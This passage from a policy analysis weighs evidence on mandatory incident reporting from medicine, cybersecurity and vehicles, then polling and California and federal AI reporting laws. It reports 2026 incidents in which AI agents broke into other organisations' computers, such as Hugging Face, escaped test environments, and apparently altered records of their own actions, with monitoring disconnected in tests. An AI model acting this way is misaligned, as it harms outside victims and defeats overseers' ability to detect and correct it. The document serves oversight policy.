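New York requires hospitals to report adverse events to the state. Dixon and Frase compare its system with a voluntary national one run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. New York's system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, while the voluntary one received 176 from New York over a similar period. Part of the gap may be because the Joint Commission's system covers only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But *Incident Reporting*, a 2001 review by Wald and Shojania, concluded from New York's data that the voluntary database was missing at least 19 of every 20 events it was meant to record.

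Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making patients safer. The state used it to write new rules in 2001 for preventing operations on the wrong patient or body part, and such operations fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. This is weak evidence because a drop of eight in one year could easily be chance, there is no figure from before the rules, and the hospitals reported the numbers themselves.

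Medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim found that these mandatory reports made up 90% of the reports in the agency's central database, so the agency would know far less if reporting were voluntary. This figure does not show whether the devices became safer.

Researchers can measure under-reporting unusually well in hospitals because they can check patients' charts for errors that nobody reported. Wald and Shojania cite one study in which staff reported only 1.5% of adverse events, and another in which the usual reporting system caught 6% of injuries caused by drugs. In a third, researchers asked doctors directly about events, and the doctors' answers overlapped with the hospital's own reports in only one case out of 168. Daily reminders increased reporting at another hospital, but reporting fell quickly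 once they stopped.

Wald and Shojania's review is the strongest evidence for scepticism. They doubted that good data would ever link reporting to better outcomes, partly because hospitals use the reports in such different ways. This doesn't show that reporting fails, and they still thought it had helped other industries. But harm in hospitals has remained common. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a recent paper on improving hospital reporting, cites a 2018 study that found preventable harm in 7% of stays at 11 Massachusetts hospitals.

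Reporting also takes staff time. A blog post from the Society of Hospital Medicine estimates that 30 million reports a year would cost American hospitals $2.4 billion, and says that most reports yield little insight.

### Cyber incidents

A 2022 law known as CIRCIA requires providers of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to write the detailed rules. In 2024, Dixon and Frase described the law as part of a recent shift towards mandatory reporting, but had no results from it to cite. The law also added to many other reporting requirements for cyber incidents. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45, some of them duplicates.

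The older state laws on data breaches provide the strongest evidence that a reporting duty can work. Kesari's 2023 study, as Wei and Heim summarise it, found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Where states closed the loophole for encrypted data, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This suggests that how a law defines a reportable incident matters about as much as having a reporting duty at all.

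Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain and many don't know which company lost their data. Still, the complaints come from consumers, so a company cannot improve the figures just by reporting fewer breaches. Companies probably took more care because they did not want to report a breach to a prosecutor. If so, the benefit came from accountability, and a system that promises never to punish anyone might not produce it.

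### Crashes of automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to Dixon and Frase, the agency had investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. From July 2021 to May 2023 it recorded 522.

They think the order probably explains much of the increase, which is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only crashes that the agency chose to investigate. More cars also had these systems by 2023. The figures show only that the agency learned of more crashes, which is the first step towards preventing them.

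A crash is a clear trigger for reporting. The same agency had much more trouble when it required carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects without specifying which ones. Wei and Heim write that manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers. One later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were unrelated to safety.

### How many near misses are there for every accident?

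The estimate Wei and Heim cite from medicine, that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, is poorly supported. It comes from Wald and Shojania, who give a range of 3 to 300. They didn't measure the ratio themselves but took the range from earlier papers, including one by Barach and Small. Barach and Small didn't measure it either. They cite three works from the 1990s, one of which is about a computer program that helps doctors hand over patients.

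The range also combines two kinds of event. In medicine, a near miss is an error that somebody catches, as when a pharmacist stops an order of penicillin for a patient with a dangerous allergy. If the patient receives a similar drug and happens not to react, that is a "no-harm event". Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss covers both. The difference is important for AI because developers learn that a safeguard works when a sandbox contains an agent, but not when the agent gets out and by luck does no damage.

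The number 300 also appears in a famous ratio from the 1930s, though there is no sign that the medical figure comes from it. H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. That is only ten harmless accidents for each injury, major or minor. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports criticism that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that the original files no longer exist. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a study of mine safety, says researchers have struggled to replicate the findings.

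Current hospital data give lower ratios. The table below counts near misses and no-harm events together as harmless.

| Reports studied | Harmless events per harmful event | Harmless events per severe injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,290 reports about MRI scans at one medical centre | 3.1 | 97 |
| About 14,000 reports about inpatients at another | 2.4 | 99 |
| 200 reports at a South African hospital | 0.4 | Not given |
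| Reports by medical imaging staff | 0.4 | Not given |

The first row comes from *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI in a large academic medical center* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016). Wei and Heim cite this study as finding no harm in 82% of incidents, but the figure in its abstract is about 75%. The second row comes from *In-Hospital Patient Safety Events, Healthcare Costs and Utilization*, and the third from *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*.

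The ratio depends on what counts as harm. In the first two rows, it is about 3 to 1 for any harm and about 100 to 1 for severe harm. It also depends on what people report. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, the source of the last row, suggests that near misses made up only 26% of reports because staff find harmful events easier to identify and more important to report. A Swedish study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *MRI safety survey finds two-thirds of incidents go unreported* (2021) also suggests underreporting. These figures therefore describe what hospital staff reported, which may be very different from what happened.

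We can't infer the ratio for AI from any of them. A regulator that used the medical range to plan its staffing could be wrong by a factor of 100.

The case for collecting near misses also assumes that minor and severe events have similar causes. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) lists this as one of the two basic claims of Heinrich's theory. If the causes differ, a company could eliminate its minor incidents and have just as many disasters. An article in a journal of ASSP, a professional body for safety specialists, cites a 2002 study which suggested that concentrating on minor incidents did not reduce major ones. The assumption seems more plausible for some AI incidents than for others. If an agent uses the same unpatched flaw to reach a harmless server and a hospital, both events have the same cause. But investigating why a model filed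 forms on the wrong website may teach us little about how another model would help someone build a weapon.

### What Wei and Heim conclude from nine industries

Wei and Heim's other industries are pesticides, pharmaceuticals, dams, rail and workplace safety. Besides clear definitions, they draw several lessons about design:

- **Collect reports from more than one group.** Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state agencies all report harm from pesticides, because no one of them sees all of it.
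- **Consider an agency that does not regulate the industry.** People may be more candid with an agency that can't punish them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own supervision look bad.
- **Make reporting simple.** The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that passes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other events to the right agency.
- **Settle the legal consequences in advance.** In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records.
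- **Use voluntary channels to fill the gaps.** Severe accidents are rare, so an industry that studies only those learns slowly.

These lessons come mostly from practices that are common or well regarded in the nine industries. Only a few are based on measured results, and a practice can be common because companies find it convenient.

*To Err Is Human*, an influential National Academies report on medical errors, says mandatory systems also make every organisation invest something in safety, so careful ones are at less of a disadvantage. The same argument applies to AI developers that search their logs thoroughly.

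### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Ortega argues that nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens are good models for AI because the worst failures in all of them could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason for governments to want reports from AI developers, but it doesn't show that the reports would be as easy to get or as useful as they are in those industries.

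Medical devices are a better comparison. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, much as device manufacturers know most about their own products' malfunctions. It therefore makes sense in both cases to make the company responsible for reporting.

Incidents are much harder to recognise in AI than in aviation, because a plane crash is obvious but a developer whose system has successfully deceived it will think that nothing is wrong. Hospitals are a closer match, because many of their errors are visible only to someone who reads the charts. If AI developers' staff reported incidents at the same rate as hospital staff, most incidents would go unreported even if nobody tried to hide them.

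Hospitals have also found a partial solution. Wald and Shojania describe computer searches for signs of an error, such as an order for naloxone, which reverses narcotic overdoses. A developer could likewise search its logs for blocked connections or unexpected use of passwords. These searches would detect an AI system's break-ins more reliably than its lies.

Incident records are less trustworthy in AI than in medicine or aviation. Hospital reporting assumes that the people who saw an incident can describe it. When an AI agent works alone overnight, the only account may be the agent's own. If a pilot gives a self-serving account of a near miss, investigators can check it against the flight recorder. But an agent may be able to alter the equivalent record of its actions, as OpenAI's agents did.

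**The regulator may also lack expertise.** Accident investigators have developed their methods over decades, but Wei and Heim found no agreed way to classify or investigate AI incidents. A regulator that relies on developers to explain their own reports risks adopting their view of the problem. Wei and Heim raise this concern about using the FAA as a model, since it is known for working closely with airlines. They also note that the FAA runs one of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

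**The small number of AI developers** could both help and hinder incident reporting. A regulator can get to know every company, and the companies have a shared interest in preventing disasters because one company's disaster could hurt the rest, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. But AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and Wei and Heim think this may discourage voluntary reporting.

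With so few companies, it will also be hard to tell whether a mandate works. Kesari could look for an effect across many states and many complaints. If a law cut serious incidents at frontier developers from 50 one year to 45 the next, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

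## How strong is public support?

In a summer 2026 poll of Massachusetts voters, 86% supported requiring big AI companies to tell the state about serious safety problems within 15 days, and 7% were opposed. For problems that could soon kill or seriously hurt people, 91% supported a 24-hour deadline. But both questions describe a rule much like California's, which the state interpreted as not covering the Hugging Face break-in. No published poll seems to have asked whether companies should have to report an escape that hurts nobody.

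### The Massachusetts poll

The figures come from MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026). The pollsters questioned 1,264 registered voters by phone, text and online between 23 June and 1 July, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. State lawmakers were considering an AI safety bill at the time, and the poll tested nine of its requirements. Two concerned incident reports:

- Companies would have to tell the attorney general about "serious AI safety problems within 15 days of finding them". 68% of voters strongly supported this and 18% somewhat supported it.
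- Companies would have to report an urgent problem "within 24 hours if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt". 79% strongly supported this and 12% somewhat supported it.

The second requirement is hard to oppose as worded, since a voter would have to say that a company may keep quiet while people are in danger. The first is a better test, but it doesn't define "serious", so a voter's support for it doesn't show whether they would want a report about 20 incomplete visa applications.

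The pollsters gave voters no argument against any of the nine requirements. If they asked their questions in the order of the published results, voters had also just considered whether unregulated AI could enable chemical, biological or nuclear harms, and had learned that New York and California already had similar rules. Both would tend to raise support.

The poll closed ten days before the main attack on Hugging Face began, so respondents were not reacting to that news. Support may have grown since, but opinion on a more general question hardly changed between March and late September, when Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

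### What other polls measure

Most pollsters have asked about AI safety rules in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

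People who would accept slower development for the sake of safety would probably accept incident reports too, since reporting is a much smaller burden. This inference calls for caution, because a reporting duty aimed at escaped agents addresses the less common of two worries in the same poll. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

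In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that came closer to the purpose of mandatory reporting, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026). But people who share that goal may still disagree about whether sending reports to an agency would help achieve it.

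In Britain, YouGov asked about AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing, and 56% of the public held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible. To prevent such incidents, 64% favoured making companies legally liable for the damage, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, 42% independent audits before deployment and 24% self-regulation by the industry. YouGov published no figure for a duty to report. These percentages are lower than most American ones, perhaps because respondents picked measures from a list and did not necessarily oppose those they left unticked.

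### Is reporting more popular than other rules?

Support for different rules can't be reliably compared across the Massachusetts and Quinnipiac polls, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Comparing rules within one poll is safer, and three national surveys also allow this. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers 1,690 US adults questioned on 18 and 19 June. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters questioned the week before. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,202 adults questioned in July and August 2025. The University of Maryland team that ran this survey gave respondents arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision.

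| Poll | Proposal | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassINC Polling Group | Report urgent dangers within 24 hours | 91% | 5% |
| | Report serious problems within 15 days | 86% | 7% |
| | Pay up to $1 million for each violation | 77% | 11% |
| | Create a public fund for AI innovation | 50% | 31% |
| Verasight | Publish the results of safety tests | 89% | 11% |
| | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% |
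| | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | About 20% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Government test before use, for AI that makes important decisions about people | 79% | Not given |
| | Tell the government, on request, how that AI was trained | 74% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 21% | 66% preferred mandatory standards |
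| | Bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 70% wanted states to keep some authority |

In Massachusetts, more people opposed the fines than either reporting requirement, and strong support was lower for the fines (56%) than for the 15-day report (68%). Support for fines matters because a reporting duty without a penalty is easy to ignore. Still, 77% supported the fines, and most of the difference in overall support came from more people answering "don't know".

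The gap is clearer in Verasight's results, where about 11% opposed making companies publish safety tests and nearly twice as many opposed letting the government block a risky system. Publishing a test is different from reporting an incident, but both require a company to disclose information without letting anyone block its product.

In the Maryland survey, by contrast, slightly more people supported a government test that an AI program must pass before use than supported disclosure of its training. That disclosure might expose trade secrets, so it is a heavier demand than an incident report. Even so, the result suggests voters may not always prefer disclosure to approval before use.

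Support drops much further for a ban on AI development or for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress acts and 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

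Voters seem to support mandatory reporting a little more than approval rules and far more than a ban. The difference between reporting and approval matters a great deal to companies and legislators but looks fairly small to the public.

### How far do the parties agree?

Averaged across the nine Massachusetts requirements, strong support was 75% among Democrats, 71% among independents and others, and 56% among Republicans, according to *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela, 2026). The broadcaster GBH gave the average for all voters as 56% in *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), but it was 68%. Koczela's presentation gives no party figures for the two reporting requirements alone.

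Massachusetts leans heavily Democratic, but average support would fall only from 68% to about 66% if Democrats and Republicans each made up 45% of voters and independents the other 10%. This assumes that Republicans elsewhere would answer like those in Massachusetts, and they may well be more sceptical.

National polls mostly find majority support in both parties. Gallup reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support protecting whistleblowers (70% to 68%) and, in the Maryland survey, government tests (84% to 81%).

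Partisan differences are larger than the institute suggests when it calls them "negligible". The parties are two to six points apart on its main safety questions, but Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a 12-point gap on formal government review of advanced models before wide release, which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported. About three-quarters of Democrats also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

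Differences between states do not follow party lines either. A 50-state academic survey described in Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* found attitudes to AI regulation divided nationwide. People in Missouri and Washington felt most strongly about a lack of oversight, while New Yorkers and Tennesseans worried most about government overreach. New York is one of the few states that have passed a law on frontier models.

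### How wording moves the numbers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads, which is called agreement bias. The AI Policy Institute's survey gives a rough idea of how large this bias is because the same sample answered questions in several formats. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. When respondents had to choose between government oversight and a lighter alternative, 62% to 78% chose oversight. When asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal, 59% to 71% supported it. The questions also differed in substance, so agreement bias cannot explain the whole gap.

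The alternative offered mattered even more. The institute described a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each quote one of these results as proof that Americans agree with them.

The institute's closest question to whether incident reporting should be mandatory or voluntary was about government review of the most capable models. Required review was preferred by 65% of respondents and voluntary review by 22%, which is three times the share that opposed the 15-day report in Massachusetts. Massachusetts voters were also more divided when they had to choose between two approaches, with 59% saying the government should oversee companies whose models create serious risks and 23% saying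 companies should ensure safety without government interference.

Polls found majority support for California's vetoed bill SB 1047, though support was lower when voters heard opponents' arguments. In a 2024 poll by David Binder Research that described the bill only in terms of safety tests and safeguards against catastrophic harm, 77% of California voters supported it. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from both sides, such as the concern that these laws would hurt small developers most, and found 59% in support and 20% opposed. Republicans supported the bill by 44% to 33%, no longer a majority. The institute then wrote new questions with an economist who opposed the bill, and just over six in ten voters supported it, according to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*.

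Support also varies with the drawback of regulation that a question mentions. Quinnipiac and Gallup both mentioned slower development, and respondents still chose safety by about nine to one. But in March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to compare the risk of limited regulation with the risk that strict rules might let a country like China take the lead in AI. Only 43% thought limited regulation was riskier, while 33% thought strict regulation was and 23% were unsure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China.

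Competition with China is a less natural objection to incident reporting than to strict regulation, because filing a report does not stop a company from developing AI. Opponents would more likely say that reports expose trade secrets or overwhelm officials with trivial cases. Nobody seems to have polled the public on those arguments.

If a poll on incident reporting included opposing arguments, support would probably be lower than in Massachusetts but still well above half. Support for SB 1047 was 18 points lower in the poll that included opposing arguments, and the same drop would take support for the 15-day report from 86% to 68%. The Maryland survey suggests a smaller drop. Its respondents heard the strongest arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions, and 59% to 69% found those arguments convincing, yet 74% to 79% still supported the proposals. Support of 65% to 80%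 for a mandatory incident report seems a reasonable guess. This estimate does not cover reports of harmless escapes or near misses.

### Sponsors, samples and knowledge

Anthropic paid for the Massachusetts poll. GBH notes that the company has long supported stronger government oversight than many of its competitors have, so it had an interest in the result. The pollsters published their full questions, so readers can see the one-sided wording.

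Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill, but a co-sponsor of the bill commissioned the poll. Sponsors' interests alone cannot explain the high numbers, because Verasight paid for its own survey and Quinnipiac is a university, and both found support above 85% for some safety rules. The more likely cause is that the questions in all these polls mention a danger or a safeguard and leave out most of the case against the rule.

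Sampling is a smaller worry. The AI Policy Institute and the Maryland team both used opt-in panels of people who sign up to take surveys online. These people may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting by age or education does not correct and a margin of error does not measure. But support was at least as high in the Massachusetts poll, which drew its sample from the state's voter file, and in the Verasight survey, which recruited partly by random mail and text messages.

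Polls on whistleblower protections suggest how much measured support can depend on the survey. In Massachusetts, 88% supported protecting AI company employees who report serious safety problems. In the AI Policy Institute's national survey, about 70% of each main party supported whistleblower protections. The surveys differed in population and wording, so the gap doesn't mean either figure is wrong. Support for incident reporting might be lower by a similar amount in a national poll than in Massachusetts.

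Many respondents knew little about the rules. In Massachusetts, 81% had heard little or nothing about the state's efforts to write them. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they were not familiar enough with a dispute between the government and Anthropic to say whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety. Verasight's questions about support for regulations seem to have offered no "not sure" option, since the percentages for the four published answers add up to 100%, so some of the 89% who backed disclosure may have had no real opinion.

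Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, reports that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. In Australia, Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of people had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute. Most respondents preferred a balance between safety and innovation, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

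People can reasonably want a company to report a dangerous failure without knowing what a sandbox is. But their limited knowledge means they have not made up their minds on the details where the laws differ, such as whether companies should have to report failures in internal tests.

### Would anyone vote on it?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though polls showed public support for it. Support of 80% puts little pressure on a governor if few supporters will remember the bill at the next election.

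Incident reporting is unlikely to be anyone's main reason for voting. The Massachusetts pollsters asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to describe their biggest concern in their own words. About 32% mentioned jobs and the economy, 15% mentioned misuse or abuse of power (a category that included AI taking over), and 6% mentioned a lack of regulation or ethics. AI became a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, but Claims Journal attributes this largely to data centres and fears of job losses.

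A voter who cares about AI safety may not know which party to choose. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's performance on the issue, but their reasons could range from electricity prices to his opposition to slowing development.

The low opposition may matter more to a legislator than the high support, because voting for such a rule may win few votes but probably won't lose many. Only 7% of Massachusetts voters opposed the 15-day report, including 4% who strongly opposed it.

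## Why do companies and lawmakers resist this rule less than others?

Companies and lawmakers seem to resist mandatory incident reporting less than other rules mostly because it does not stop a company from releasing a model, and because the duties that American states have passed so far would almost never require a report. The second reason should worry anyone who hopes to widen the duty, since a company that accepts a rule under which it rarely has to report may fight one that makes it file every month.

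### What companies and politicians have said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for using "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, but would have preferred a federal law.

OpenAI took longer to accept the rule. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI objected to a separate set of state rules but not to incident reporting, which the EU code already included.

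Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. The company supported the law only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, then also called for federal reporting requirements. Lehane's article lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" and does not mention the earlier lobbying.

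Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which accepts a narrow reporting duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal preemption. It also reports that some venture capitalists feared the law would indirectly raise costs for the companies they fund, while others saw good governance as a sign that a start-up was ready to grow.

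Trade associations were more hostile. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber of Progress mainly objected to the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to publish safety plans. The California Chamber's coalition did object to incident reporting, calling the bill's approach "fundamentally incompatible" with an industry in which other companies modify and run a developer's models. A developer's silence is weak evidence of consent, since its trade association may be fighting the bill.

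In Congress, members of both parties have sponsored reporting bills. When Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced his, his office published praise from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who said the bill would inform the government "without dictating how companies innovate". Democrats have pressed OpenAI for facts that a report might have contained. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that OpenAI may have limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The White House has demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, but it has also tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

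Although this rule meets less resistance than others, it has not become federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* quotes Beall as saying that no AI legislation "has had much of a chance", although public demand for action was growing.

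### What California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. Both bills required developers to report safety incidents, but SB 53 dropped or weakened most of SB 1047's other requirements for developers.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
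|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Safeguards | Developers had to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
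| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a developer could have faced a penalty of about $10 million for a first violation involving even the smallest of them.

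In the veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as early priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

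SB 53's reporting duty also became weaker before the bill passed. The July 2025 draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also covered a loss of control that damaged property, and the committee proposed defining property to include intangible things. Under that wording, the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report the theft of Hugging Face's private code. The final law requires a report in either category only if the incident causes death or injury. The California Chamber's coalition had asked legislators in a letter to "eliminate vague triggers", though that does not prove the letter caused the change.

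The state senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence of support for incident reporting, because senators voted before the July amendments added the reporting duty. At the time, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre.

### A report does not block a release

This explanation fits the history well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which could have barred a release, and later accepted several duties that could not prevent one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed incident reporting, audits and a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, but said the evaluating agency should not "approve or block deployments".

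Incident reporting cannot block a release, but that does not fully explain why it meets less resistance. The Chamber of Progress called SB 53's duty to publish safety plans impractical, even though that duty could not block a release either. OpenAI still cares about being able to release models freely, but it no longer rejects every limit on development. In September it backed the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and The Next Web reports that Lehane wants a national law to include a way of pausing development.

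### Few companies have to file

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. The legislature narrowed the law before passing it. The early July draft had no revenue threshold, the committee proposed $100 million, and the final law applies its fines and heavier duties to companies with revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 covers few companies, which explains why most start-ups did not fight it but not why the covered companies gave in. The covered companies bear nearly all the cost and can afford lobbyists, so if the rule seriously threatened them, they would probably resist harder than thousands of small firms that each had little at stake.

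Large companies may even gain from regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for monitoring and security could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. The moat argument applies much more to monitoring than to reporting, because filling in a form after a serious incident costs little, even for a small company.

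### Companies already keep the records

Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Senator Wiener's office likewise described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law.

That was true of publishing safety frameworks, but the incidents of 2026 cast doubt on whether it was true of incident reporting. Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet from training or test environments without permission. According to a letter from his office, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to describe or count it. Even if a company has the records to answer such a question, as OpenAI may have, it may not be willing to share them.

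Reporting what a company already knows may cost it little, but finding out what its agents are doing is expensive. A letter from state attorneys general (2026) cites reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. OpenAI has since said that stronger security for training and testing brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### People who disagree about the danger can both use it

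Ziosi and coauthors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Incident reports are useful both to people who fear AI, who get an early warning, and to people who think the fear is exaggerated, who get a chance to show that serious incidents are rare.

Newsom's conduct fits this explanation better than any other. He vetoed one bill for lacking an empirical basis, asked experts for advice, and then signed another meant to collect evidence. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office promised to boost innovation and protect public safety.

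The wish for evidence explains why Newsom and the legislature chose reporting, but not why they required so little of it. Legislators removed the broader triggers that would have produced reports, and kept ones that apply mostly after somebody has died or been injured. Ziosi and coauthors themselves say that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

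### A common rule protects candid companies

Anthropic warned in 2025 that competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. If the law requires every company to disclose incidents, a candid company no longer looks more dangerous than a secretive one. Anthropic had good reason to worry, since police criticised it for the delay when it reported its model's false homicide tip, while Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked.

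OpenAI's request for a wider law is harder to explain this way, since critics had faulted the company for disclosing too slowly. By August, though, the Hugging Face attack was already public, and a new reporting requirement would have applied equally to competitors whose incidents were still private.

Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out, according to The Next Web, that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. A company can sincerely want common rules and still prefer that the government it finds easiest to persuade write them.

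### The incidents hurt outsiders

It is awkward for a technology company to oppose mandatory warnings when another technology company plainly needed one. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The next day, the attorneys general pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the victim had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

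The incidents probably strengthened existing support for reporting. Newsom signed SB 53 ten months before the attack, and Moran introduced the federal bill 16 days before it. After the attack, OpenAI asked to widen California's law, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut their deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

### The triggers almost never apply

Sceptics say companies accept reporting laws because those laws require almost nothing. None of the publicly known incidents of 2026 clearly required a report under SB 53. A company that endorses such a law gets credit for supporting regulation and may never have to file a report.

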